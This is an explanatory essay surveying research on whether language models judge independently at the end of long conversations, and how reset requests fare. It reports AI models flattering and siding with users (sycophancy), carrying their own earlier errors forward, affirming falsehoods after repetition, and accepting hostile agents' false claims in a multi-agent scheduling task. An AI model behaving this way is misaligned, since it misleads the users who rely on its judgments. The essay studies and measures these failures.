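# Can a language model give an independent judgment from inside a long, contaminated conversation?

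## What an independent judgment would be for a model that rereads the whole conversation

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to hold conversations, and many people ask them to judge whether an essay is good, an argument holds, or a business plan will work. Earlier parts of a conversation can shift such a judgment. Researchers have studied this shift mostly under the name *sycophancy*, which means siding with or praising the user more than the evidence warrants. An obvious remedy is to ask the assistant, in the same conversation, to be neutral or to give a second opinion. Testing whether this works requires defining the judgment that the request is supposed to restore.

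Suppose a user spends eighty friendly turns with an assistant on a plan to open a café. The assistant praises the concept, suggests names, calls the location inspired and helps draft a letter to the landlord. Then the user asks it to set all that aside and rate the plan neutrally from 1 to 10. This is a *reset request*, a message inside the conversation that asks the model to be neutral, disregard earlier material or give a second opinion.

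The user will probably treat the rating as new evidence about the café. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examines what happens when such a reply isn't new evidence. A person tells a chatbot their hypothesis and treats the reply as an unbiased sample of how the world is. If the chatbot generates its replies by assuming the hypothesis is true, the person grows more confident with each one but gets no closer to the truth. This happens even to someone who has no particular wish to hear good news and who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability based on evidence.

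### Tokens, turns and roles

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The *context* is all the text a model reads before it writes its next reply, including system instructions, earlier turns, documents and tool results. Markers in the text label each message as the user's (a *user turn*), the model's (an *assistant turn*) or a system message, which holds the developer's instructions.

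The marks are only labels and don't prove who wrote each turn. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the programmer's software sends the full conversation with every request. That conversation may include assistant turns that Claude never wrote. In a newer optional mode, Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes so that the software doesn't have to resend it, but the earlier turns are still part of the context. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the input for each turn contains all the previous history plus the current user message, and text that the servers have cached to save money counts like any other text. The largest Claude models accept up to a million tokens, many times the length of an eighty-turn conversation about a café.

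A reset request therefore adds text without removing any. When the model produces its rating, its input is eighty turns of enthusiasm and one sentence asking for neutrality. The same is true when a developer adds a new system instruction partway through, since that instruction also goes at the end of the history.

Some products do remove text to save space. A chat interface may drop the oldest turns once the context window is full, and on some older Claude models it strips out the reasoning that the model wrote before its earlier replies. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a procedure programmers can use to replace older turns with a summary written by the model. These measures don't provide a clean start, because dropping the oldest turns could delete the café's budget and leave the praise, and a summary of eighty admiring turns may well record that the plan is strong.

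### Why rereading does not settle the question

The neutral rating isn't necessarily contaminated, because a model can read a passage and make almost no use of it. A mechanism in the network called attention computes how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction, and that contribution can be close to zero.

In the main stage of training, models get some practice at discounting earlier text. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) reports that developers commonly pack several documents into one training sequence, and that the makers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 did so without blocking attention between documents. When a page of tax law follows a recipe, the model's predictions about tax law would get worse if the recipe influenced them, so training pushes the model to discount the recipe. But within a single document, training pushes the model to use earlier text, because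 it usually helps predict what follows, and a long chat looks much more like one document than like several.

Developers can also train for this independence directly. Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to behave the same way with and without irrelevant cues such as leading questions, which reduced the cues' influence. The architecture therefore does not determine whether a model will weigh the eighty turns heavily.

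How much the earlier conversation affects a model's answer has to be measured, and it varies a great deal between models. One experiment in *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) gave several models the same final question after different conversation histories. One model answered 41 of 46 questions correctly with no history and only 16 with the full earlier conversation. It got 42 right after a neutral exchange, so the loss came from what the conversation contained, not simply from having earlier turns. A second model went from 32 correct answers out of 34 to 30, a difference that could easily be chance.

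### Agreement with the clean-context answer

A *contaminated conversation* is a conversation history containing material that should not affect the model's answer to the current question but might, such as flattery, pressure or the model's own earlier mistakes. The *clean-context answer* is the answer the same model gives when it is given the relevant evidence without that history. From here on, an *independent judgment* means one that matches the clean-context answer.

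Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, write the condition in one line, which they also use as a training target:

π(y | h) ≈ π(y | c)

Here π is the model, y is a possible answer, h is the history and c is a clean prompt containing the same relevant evidence. The vertical bar means "given". *Position* (2026), which argues for training models towards self-consistency, treats this condition as one of a wider family of *invariances*, in which certain changes to the input should not change the output. It describes sycophancy as a failure of invariance to the user's preferences.

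The formula compares probabilities because chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. The same model may rate the same plan 4 on one run and 5 on the next, so a single pair of answers shows little. To measure the gap between the two whole sets of probabilities, researchers often use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D(h ‖ c) = Σ π(y | h) × ln [ π(y | h) / π(y | c) ], summed over all answers y

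Each possible answer has a probability with the history and a probability without it. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, weighted by the probabilities with the history. It is zero when the history makes no difference, and it grows large when an answer that is very unlikely without the history becomes likely with it.

Suppose a model is asked whether the café is worth investing in, and its probability of answering yes is 0.3 in a clean context and 0.8 at the end of the friendly conversation. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. If a reset request lowers the probability of yes to 0.55, halfway back to 0.3, the divergence falls to about 0.13, a quarter of what it was. Anyone who reports how much of the gap a request closed should therefore state whether they measured it in probability or divergence. The divergence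 also depends on direction, so swapping the clean and contaminated probabilities changes it from 0.53 to 0.58.

For longer answers, Lin and colleagues measure the divergence between the model's next-token probabilities under the two contexts at each token, holding the answer so far fixed. The divergence between whole answers equals the sum of these token-by-token divergences, averaged over answers that the model writes with the history in view. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence between whole answers is at most ε, the probability of any event, such as a rating above 7, differs between the two contexts by at most √(ε/2). In the invented example, the bound is 0.52 and the actual difference is 0.5.

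The divergence measures different things depending on what an experimenter compares. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, used it to track how far models wander from a user's goal over a conversation. They compared each model with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which read the original goal and the same conversation. A history that pushed both models the same way would barely change that divergence. The clean-context comparison uses the same model and changes only the history.

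### Accuracy, shared errors and contrariness

A judgment can be independent and still be wrong. Lin and colleagues state that they do not assume a model's answers to the clean prompt are always correct. In one of their tests, the small model Qwen3-8B solved 20% of a set of hard competition mathematics problems with the clean prompt. If it had reproduced that behaviour perfectly at the end of a messy conversation, its judgments would have been independent, but it would still have failed 80% of the problems.

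Conversely, if the café really deserves an 8, the flattery led the model to the right number. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) points to a version of this in models that revise their probabilities too little. A push towards the user's opinion can bring these models closer to the Bayesian answer for the wrong reason. The paper's measure of sycophancy doesn't require known correct answers, so it can be used on moral or cultural questions that lack them.

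In statistics, two judges' errors are independent when a mistake by one gives no information about whether the other is also mistaken. Language models' errors are far from independent in this sense. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models. By Kish's formula for correlated votes, that panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, or 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391). All nine models were wrong together on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a ten-judge panel was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. In that study, the errors of two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training were more strongly correlated (0.36 to 0.39) than those of different models were on average (0.24).

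If the café owner starts two fresh sessions (new conversations with the same model, without the earlier turns), both may be free of the flattery and still make the same mistake about restaurant rents. Because the same model produces both judgments, they are far from independent of each other, even though neither depends on the earlier conversation.

A harsh judgment can depend on the user as much as a flattering one does. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 sixty disputes between two parties and varied which side the user claimed as their own. They measured the model's leaning as a *logit difference*, the logarithm of the odds between two possible answers. Zero means even odds, and each further unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A position gained 9.34 units on average when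 it belonged to the user. When the model was told not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected, and the user's position lost 5.94 units. The verdict still depended on which side the user claimed, but in the opposite direction.

A model can also disagree readily because it ignores everything, including good reasons. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained open models to keep a correct answer when a user merely pushed back. On a fact-checking task, one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave in 32.9 percentage points less often. But when the researchers gave it a reference note with the evidence, it also corrected its wrong answers 53.7 points less often.

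Newer and larger models show a similar pattern without any special training. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models changed an answer when someone asserted a different one, which was correct in half the cases. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. Opus 5's lower rate may not mean that it judges more independently, because it took up the same suggestion only 27% of the time when the source was described as trustworthy, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

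### Contamination and evidence

An independent judgment therefore depends on the clean prompt, which must leave out the contamination and keep the evidence. Somebody has to decide which parts of the history are evidence and which are contamination.

Much of the sorting is easy. The café's budget, which the user pasted in at turn twelve, belongs in the clean prompt, but the compliments do not. Requirements that the user built up over several turns belong there too. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a light travel laptop, then adds a limit of $900 and good Linux support, then rejects a suggestion in three words. A model that read only those three words would avoid the history's influence but could not give a useful answer. A model can discount bad history and still use what it needs from earlier turns. Lin and colleagues trained a model to resist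 its own earlier guesses, and it could still retrieve a number that appeared only in one of its earlier replies, with no loss of accuracy.

Ma and colleagues give a clear example from each end of the scale. A user who says only that an answer seems wrong and asks whether the model is sure has supplied no new information, while a user who provides a reference note naming Max Bruch as the composer of a violin concerto has supplied some. In general, Shapira and colleagues propose judging a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be true, since a credible source can be mistaken and a baseless assertion can happen to be right.

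A harder case arises when the user says at turn forty, "I ran two cafés on this street for eleven years, and the rent figure is realistic." If this is true, a sensible judge would give it weight, since such a person knows the rents. But the model can't verify the claim, and the user wants a high rating. A clean prompt that omits the sentence withholds a relevant fact, while including it could make the model defer too much to the user. Shapira and colleagues deliberately leave open how much weight claimed expertise and stated confidence should get, because that depends on the stakes and on the assistant's intended role.

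Atwell and colleagues split the effect of such a sentence by asking the model for a probability under three conditions: with no opinion given, with an opinion attributed to an unnamed third party, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. The change from the first condition to the second shows how much weight the model gives the opinion when a stranger holds it. Any further change in the third is excess, caused by the opinion coming from the user. In the café case, the second condition would attribute the view that the rent is realistic to a person who ran two cafés on the street.

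The method is limited because a model may trust third parties too much. Shapira and colleagues found that false claims moved models far more often when they came from an apparently credible outside source than when the user made them. A model can also give too little weight to information because it comes from the user. When Ma and colleagues presented a reference note as the user's opinion, all four models they tested corrected fewer errors than when the same text was presented as a note. For Qwen3-8B, the rate dropped from 53.7% to 40.0%. Contamination can therefore make a model update too little on good evidence as well as too much on bad evidence. If people disagree about whether a sentence belongs in the clean prompt, an experimenter can build one prompt with it and one without, and report both answers. If the two ratings are close, including the sentence makes little difference.

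### The café in numbers

The ratings in this example are invented. Over many fresh sessions that include the budget and the other relevant facts, the café plan averages 4 out of 10. For the same question, the average is 8 at the end of the eighty turns and 6 after the reset request. The history raised the average by four points and the reset request lowered it by two, so the request closed half of the gap, (8 − 6) / (8 − 4).

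The user sees only the rating drop from 8 to 6, not the arithmetic behind it, and could easily mistake the drop for candour. If the clean rating had been 7, the same drop would have made the rating a point too harsh. The user would need the clean-context answer to tell the two situations apart.

One plan is not enough to judge a reset request by, and with several plans an average can mislead. Here are three more, also invented:

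| Plan | Clean context | In the conversation | After the reset request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Bicycle repair shop | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Tutoring agency | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Average bias | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Average distance from the clean rating | 0 | 2 | 2.7 |

The average bias is the mean of the signed differences from the clean ratings, so overrating one plan cancels underrating another. The request reduced this bias to zero, but the average distance, which ignores the signs, rose from 2 to 2.7. The request also reversed the ranking. The friendly conversation had inflated every plan's rating by the same amount, so the repair shop still ranked first, as it did in the clean ratings, but after the request it ranked last.

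Christian and Mazor found this pattern in GPT-4.1. They asked it for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and compared its answers with those it gave when the description never mentioned race or gender. In one condition, the conversation contained the full description, then a redacted rewrite, then an instruction to consider only the rewrite. Their statistical tests detected no remaining systematic effect of race or gender. Yet the answers differed by an average of 7.25 logits from those the model gave when it had never seen the information, compared with 3.85 when it had seen the information and wasn't asked to ignore it. Christian and Mazor make a similar point about sycophancy, where GPT-4.1 favoured the user in most disputes and the other party in some. They argue that a bias towards one user does not make up for a bias against another.

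## Experiments on how earlier turns change a later answer

Researchers measure how earlier turns affect an answer by putting the same final question at the end of different conversations and comparing the results. Flattery and pressure are the obvious things to vary. Large effects also appear in conversations without either, when a user explains a task a little at a time and the model guesses at an answer before it has all the details.

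### Tasks revealed one piece at a time

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took about 600 tasks that a model would normally receive in one prompt and split each across several messages. One school arithmetic problem asks how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in separate messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will answer three hours. The correct answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour.

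The other tasks included writing Python functions, querying databases and summarising documents. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, revealing at most one piece per turn and rewording it to fit the conversation. Each conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. The experiment tested fifteen models, running each task ten times under each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

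Every model did worse on every kind of task when the pieces came one at a time. Scores fell by an average of 39% relative to those from the complete prompt, even though the scoring favoured the piecemeal version by letting a model try an answer after every piece and counting only its best one.

Splitting a task into pieces might itself lower scores, by losing information or making the wording odd. To test this, Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. Models kept 95.1% of their original score, so these effects explain little of the drop. On database queries, GPT-4.1 scored 93.0% with the complete prompt, 86.5% with the list and 46.0% turn by turn. The list is close to a clean prompt in the sense used above, because it contains what the user said and none of the model's replies.

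The list still differs from the conversation in two ways. It has everything in one place, and it contains no premature answers. In the 2025 preprint of the same paper, Laban and colleagues give results for two more conditions that help to separate these. In one, the user repeats all the earlier pieces in every new message. In the other, the conversation runs as before, and then a last message tells the model that its solutions were wrong, restates every piece and asks it to try again. These are the average scores on four kinds of task:

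| How the task arrives | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete prompt | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, repeating earlier pieces | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per turn, then a full restatement | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The restatement resembles a user writing "forget all that, here is the whole thing again". It closed about half of the gap between the conversation and the single message, 55% for GPT-4o and 47% for GPT-4o-mini. Scattered information can't explain the rest, because the last message contained the entire task. The remaining difference between the two setups was the failed conversation before that message. The restatement also rescued a smaller share of failed conversations than the scores suggest. A conversation stops at the first correct answer, so the restatement should only reach conversations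 that have failed, and on that assumption it rescued roughly two in five of GPT-4o's. A line in the system instructions warning that the user would probably spread the task over several turns raised scores by only about 1%.

The models also became more erratic. When Laban and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same task, a model's good runs (its 90th percentile) were only about 15% worse than with the complete prompt, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. Chance differences in an early reply change how the rest of the conversation develops. Setting the models' sampling randomness to zero greatly reduced the gap for single prompts, but about 30 points remained in conversations. A verdict given at the end of such a conversation may therefore depend on what the model happened to guess in an early turn.

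In a smaller test on 31 tasks, splitting the instructions over just two turns was enough to raise GPT-4o's spread from 19 points to 49. Those tasks were more complicated than most in the collection, so splitting a simpler request might not have the same effect.

All of these tasks have answers that can be checked by a program or against a reference text, and none requires an opinion, such as one about a café plan. The users were simulated, and every conversation ended with complete information. Laban and colleagues think real conversations go worse than theirs because real users change their minds and leave things out. That may be right, but real users can also notice and correct a wrong assumption, while the simulated user was set up to supply the next piece of information.

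### The model's own earlier replies

If premature answers cause later errors, removing them should improve accuracy. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced each earlier reply in 103 of the arithmetic problems with a placeholder indicating only that the model had responded, and left the user's messages unchanged. Accuracy partially recovered. In some of the cases this corrected, a model had originally invented details in an early turn and later treated them as given. In one, a faulty argument had carried over from turn to turn until the model declared the problem impossible.

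Real conversations are less tidy than arithmetic in instalments, so Huang and colleagues also took 350 of them, each five to ten rounds long, from two public collections of chats. Four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, wrote new replies to the users' messages with various parts of the history missing. GPT-5 then compared each reply with the one the same model wrote from the full history. (One of the researchers checked 80 of these verdicts on quality by hand and agreed with 74.)

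Replies were often as good or better when a one-sentence summary replaced each earlier assistant turn, and often as good when the model saw only the latest exchange. Removing all the assistant's messages but keeping the user's lowered quality somewhat, and deleting everything before the current message lowered it a lot.

The earlier replies in this main test came from whatever chatbot the user had originally been talking to, so they were not necessarily the tested model's "own words", the phrase in the title. Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which each model saw its own replies. In that version, GPT-OSS-20B and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did better with all their replies deleted, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still did better with the replies kept.

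Deleting the assistant's replies hurts most when a later message refers back to them. One user asked for references to support a text and later wrote that the second one wasn't working, which a model can't interpret without the list. About 36% of the later user messages were new requests that needed no history, and on these the models did about equally well with and without their replies. On the rest, which were follow-ups, the version without assistant turns won only about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2. The same problem would arise in a long conversation about a business plan if the assistant had drafted half of the plan, because deleting its replies would remove half of what the user wants it to judge.

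Huang and colleagues use the term *context pollution* for errors and habits that spread from one reply to later ones. In one of their examples, a user asks for code that plots data using a method called UMAP, and later asks for code that uses a different method, t-SNE. The model introduced a bug by carrying over a UMAP setting when it could see its old code, but wrote the new program correctly without it.

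To see how common this is, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 classify 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 of the conversations. It marked 104 replies (14.3%) as polluted, and 39% of the conversations contained at least one. The most common kind of pollution was continuing with an earlier task or assumption after the user had asked for something else, followed by reusing code and repeating false facts.

Long inputs can degrade a model's answers whatever they contain, so Huang and colleagues took the 96 replies in those three categories and replaced the earlier assistant turns with unrelated text of the same length. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and the classifier found no pollution in any of the 96. Some of that drop was inevitable, because replies selected for being flagged once will be flagged less often on any second attempt. The filler was also random encyclopaedia passages or, in the reused-code cases,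 random Python snippets, so it contained nothing from the conversation to carry over. Still, the result makes it unlikely that length alone was the cause. In one rerun, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier replies, calling them "unrelated garbage text", although it had not written them, apparently because they were labelled as its own.

### Probes of a single model

Lin and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B solved 90.2% of a set of school maths problems when it got the complete prompt, 87.4% when it got the prompt as a list of pieces, and 65.9% when it got the pieces turn by turn.

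The researchers collected 537 cases in which the model had committed itself to a wrong number partway through a conversation. At the end, when the model had all the information, they compared the probabilities it gave to that number and to the correct answer. In 324 cases, the wrong number was still at least as likely. Masking the passages where the model had committed itself shifted the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, averaged per token, towards the correct answer by an average of 0.861 in these cases. In the other 213 cases, where the model already preferred the correct answer, masking those passages changed the gap by only 0.005 on average.

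In another test, the researchers kept every user message but replaced each earlier model reply with bland acknowledgements, such as "Received" and "Noted", that had the same number of tokens as the original reply. The model's next-token probabilities then moved closer to those it produced from the clean prompt, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is direct evidence that the model's own replies were making its judgment less independent.

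In a more direct test, Lin and colleagues gave the model the whole problem, then inserted an assistant turn claiming that a checked calculation had produced a wrong number, usually one more than the correct answer. When the user then asked for the final answer, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%. It fell only to 63.1% when they put the same wrong number in the user's message instead, as a hint from a "previous verified calculation".

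Lin and colleagues warn against concluding that the model trusts itself more than it trusts the user. The two insertions differ in wording, position and number of turns. Also, a user who sees a worked solution and then says "please provide the final answer" might only want the number repeated, and a model that reads the request that way would repeat it without making any judgment. Even so, a model that could solve nine problems in ten got two in three wrong with all the information in front of it. Lin and colleagues almost eliminated both drops through training, so the weakness isn't permanent.

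### Whether errors breed errors

These experiments suggest that one mistake makes the next more likely. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) calls this a *carryover effect* and looks for it in conversations of 20 alternating user and model turns. The paper covers false statements, refusals and sycophantic replies, and its models include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Correlation between mistakes is hard to interpret on its own, because a model that knows little about medieval Hungary will get several questions about it wrong in a row whether or not it can see its earlier answers. Deleting or replacing the earlier replies avoids this problem, because the questions stay the same and only the visible mistakes change.

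Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, did not reliably catch their own earlier errors. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's o3 kept 64% of its complete-prompt score and DeepSeek-R1 kept 61%, about the same as the other models. The reasoning models' replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions that could mislead the model later. GPT-5.2 was also reasoning before each answer when 14.3% of its replies were polluted. Size doesn't seem to help much either. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models relied on their own past output at least as much as smaller ones did.

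### The user's earlier turns

The user's side of the history can shift a judgment even when it contains nothing objectionable. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested eight models for nine biases known from human psychology, such as loss aversion and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long things will take). For each scenario, a model made a numerical decision twice, once from a plain description and once from one worded to trigger the bias. The bias score is 0 if the wording made no difference and near 1 if the bias was strong.

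The models did this with no earlier conversation, after a neutral user message, and after a message in which the user showed a bias of their own. Here are four of the eight:

| Model | No earlier turn | After a neutral turn | After a biased turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

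The neutral message raised the score in seven of the eight models. It lowered the score in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and this was the largest change in any model. In five models the score was significantly lower after an openly biased message than after a neutral one, which Weerasekara and colleagues attribute to safety training that reacts to visible bias. The models also did not copy the user's specific bias. For example, a loss-averse user made a model no more loss-averse than a user with a different bias did.

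Two features of the design make other explanations hard to exclude. First, the scenario arrives in two parts and the model writes an acknowledgement in between, so the comparison also adds an assistant turn and splits up the task, much as Laban and colleagues did on purpose. Second, the researchers averaged the size of each score and ignored its sign, so a model whose answers only became more erratic would look more biased. With those reservations, the experiment shows that ordinary conversation is not a neutral baseline for these models. All eight models are now old, and the shifts for GPT-4o are small.

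"Neutral" can also mean several things. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) separates some of these meanings by asking yes-or-no factual questions after four kinds of conversation. One kind contains only procedural confirmations, so it adds only length. The others contain chat related to the question's topic, deliberately vague references, or misleading prompts. An experimenter who used only one of the four kinds as a control could easily mistake an effect of the topic for an effect of length.

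A model tends to agree more with a user when the conversation history contains information about them. Researchers at Penn State studied personal advice and explanations of political topics, and found that conversation context made four of five models more agreeable, even where this could make the answer less accurate. Agreeableness increased most when the model had a short profile of the user stored in its memory. A profile can outlast the conversation it came from, so deleting the chat may not remove its influence.

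### The same falsehood, fifty times

Repeating a statement adds no evidence, so repetition alone is a clean test of contamination. In a *Scientific Reports* study, Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues gave seven models 100 false statements, such as "A square has five sides", and repeated each one 50 times in the same conversation. According to ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026), GPT-3.5 affirmed the falsehood most often, in 12.3% of its 5,000 turns (more than 600), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 0.08% (about 4).

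GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 statements at first, but by the fiftieth repetition it affirmed 18, so asking only once would have missed most of its errors. Some models went back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement, so the answer a user got depended on when they asked. Kelley, in *Study*, the university's own account, adds that all seven models were more susceptible on obscure topics, presumably because they had less training data on them.

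The Arizona team also tried increasingly argumentative prompts. DeepSeek-R1 did worst, affirming falsehoods in 22.2% of turns, but its replies were often sarcastic and the human annotators struggled to tell whether they were meant literally. I would not rely on that figure, including to compare models. The team then showed the models their earlier false answers in a fresh conversation, and four of the seven corrected all of theirs. The models had few such answers to correct, and some had far fewer than others.

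Arguments put a different kind of pressure on a model than repetition does. In *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), a separate model writes the most believable case it can for a wrong answer, and the model under test faces such arguments over several rounds. A good judge should consider an argument, even if only to reject it, so changing an answer in response to one is less clearly a fault than giving in to the fiftieth repetition. Simple nudging falls somewhere between the two. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes an audit of more than 40,000 questions about films and novels, in which models first judged statements and then answered again after a user pushed them towards a falsehood. Claude resisted best, and some others gave way badly.

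Repetition also makes a false claim hard to remove. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), AI agents were scheduling a meeting through shared message boards while hostile agents kept claiming that one participant was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had accepted the claim and asked it again whether the participant was travelling. With the full conversation in view, 58% of the answers were still false. Deleting the single most influential message reduced this only to 50%, because other messages made the same claim. Deleting a selected set of messages that jointly supported the claim reduced false answers to 2% and raised correct ones from 18% to 80%. Deleting the same number of messages at random left 41% of answers false.

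That last comparison tests whether shortening the history helps regardless of which messages are removed. It helped a little, but most of the improvement depended on removing the right messages. If someone deletes only the worst line of a conversation, the rest may still make the same point.

### How much remains in recent models

Many of the models in these experiments are one or two years old, and some of the effects have since shrunk. Laban's team repeated the piece-by-piece test on models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports an average drop of 33%, down from 39% in the original test. Some of the newer models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. This progress is slow compared with how much better the same generation of models became at solving the tasks themselves.

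The loss is much smaller on some other tasks. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), models used a search system to answer questions that were either asked in full at once or spread over several turns. The best model, 5.6 Luna, lost an average of 5.4 points on F1, a 100-point measure of how well an answer matches the reference, when its searches drew on the conversation history. The decline was significant in 28 of 35 combinations of search method and dataset. The researchers note that even a loss this small may erase a strong model's whole advantage over others.

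*MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether personal assistants can find and use evidence from a user's history as the state of the conversation changes. GPT-5 was steadier still here, staying with the right evidence in all three states on 76 of 100 items. Open models degraded far more, Qwen3-VL-30B by 43.1% and InternVL3.5-20B by 100%. In one of the states, GPT-5 made a quarter of its recorded calls through a search tool. This may partly explain its steadiness, since a model that goes back to the source has less need to rely on descriptions of it in the conversation.

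Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, already resisted bare repetition almost completely. Reliance on earlier assistant replies has lasted longer. In real chats, one in seven GPT-5.2 replies wrongly carried over something from earlier replies. GPT-5.2 is the most recent model for which the studies cited here have counted this.

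## Experiments that ask the model to be neutral or to disregard what came before

A user can try to fix a muddled conversation by restating the whole task, but in the experiment by Laban and colleagues this closed only about half of the gap for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Most reset requests contain much less. They tell the model to be neutral or to ignore something it has read, and the model must work out what it would have answered otherwise. To test whether a model can do this, an experimenter has to ask the same question in a clean context, with the contaminating material, and with both the material and the reset request.

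Christian and Mazor ran both experiments with GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In one experiment, the contaminating material was a person's race and gender, and in the other it was a label showing which side of a dispute was the user's. These few words would seem easier to disregard than eighty turns of praise for a café.

### Instructions to ignore race and gender

The first experiment used 65 short cases that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship, where yes always favours the person. Each case had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, for a total of 520 prompts. A ninth version left out race and gender and used "they" throughout. The model's answer to this version is the clean-context answer, or *blinded* answer. The cases came from an older dataset in which incidental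 wording also varied with race and gender, so Christian and Mazor rebuilt them from templates in which only race, gender and grammar change.

Researchers tried three instructions. One told the model not to discriminate by race or gender, and another told it to ignore the person's race and gender. The third asked what it would have decided without knowing them.

In the redacted-rewrite condition described earlier, the experimenters supplied the rewrite by *prefilling*, which means inserting text into the history as if the model had written it. They did this so that a careless rewrite by the model couldn't invalidate the test.

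These are the average distances from the blinded answer, in logits, ignoring direction:

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you didn't know | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Judge only the redacted rewrite | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction moved both models further from the answer they gave when they really didn't know. Asking directly for that answer increased the distance most, more than doubling it for GPT-4.1 and quadrupling it for Qwen.

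The rewrite did badly even though it showed the model the clean version of the case. The model gives the blinded answer when it is sent only that version.

A large shift in logits doesn't always change the model's decision. A shift from 5 to 12 raises the probability of yes from 99.3% to 99.9994%, which makes no practical difference, while an equally large shift from −3.5 to 3.5 raises it from 3% to 97%. The "if you didn't know" instruction did cause some shifts that could change decisions. It made yes much more likely, particularly in cases where the model leaned towards no when blinded.

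### Why group bias fell while the answers got worse

By another measure, the instructions helped. Without them, both models systematically favoured some groups over others. The instructions reduced these differences but did not remove them. Both models still favoured Black applicants under all three instructions, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two of them. Only the redacted rewrite left no detectable group bias.

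The two measures can move in opposite directions because group bias compares applicants with each other, while distance compares each applicant's answer with the blinded one. Here is an invented loan case with two applicants who differ only in race:

| | First applicant | Second applicant | Gap between them | Average distance from blinded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded answer | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
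| Details included | +1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Details and instruction | +4 | +4 | 0 | 5 |

The instruction made the model treat the two applicants alike, and it also raised a 27% chance of approval to 98% for both.

In the experiment, Qwen leaned more towards yes under all three instructions than when blinded, and GPT-4.1 did the same when told to ignore race and gender. The redacted rewrite pushed GPT-4.1 towards yes and Qwen towards no. A model may treat any mention of discrimination as a hint to be generous, but Christian and Mazor did not test this.

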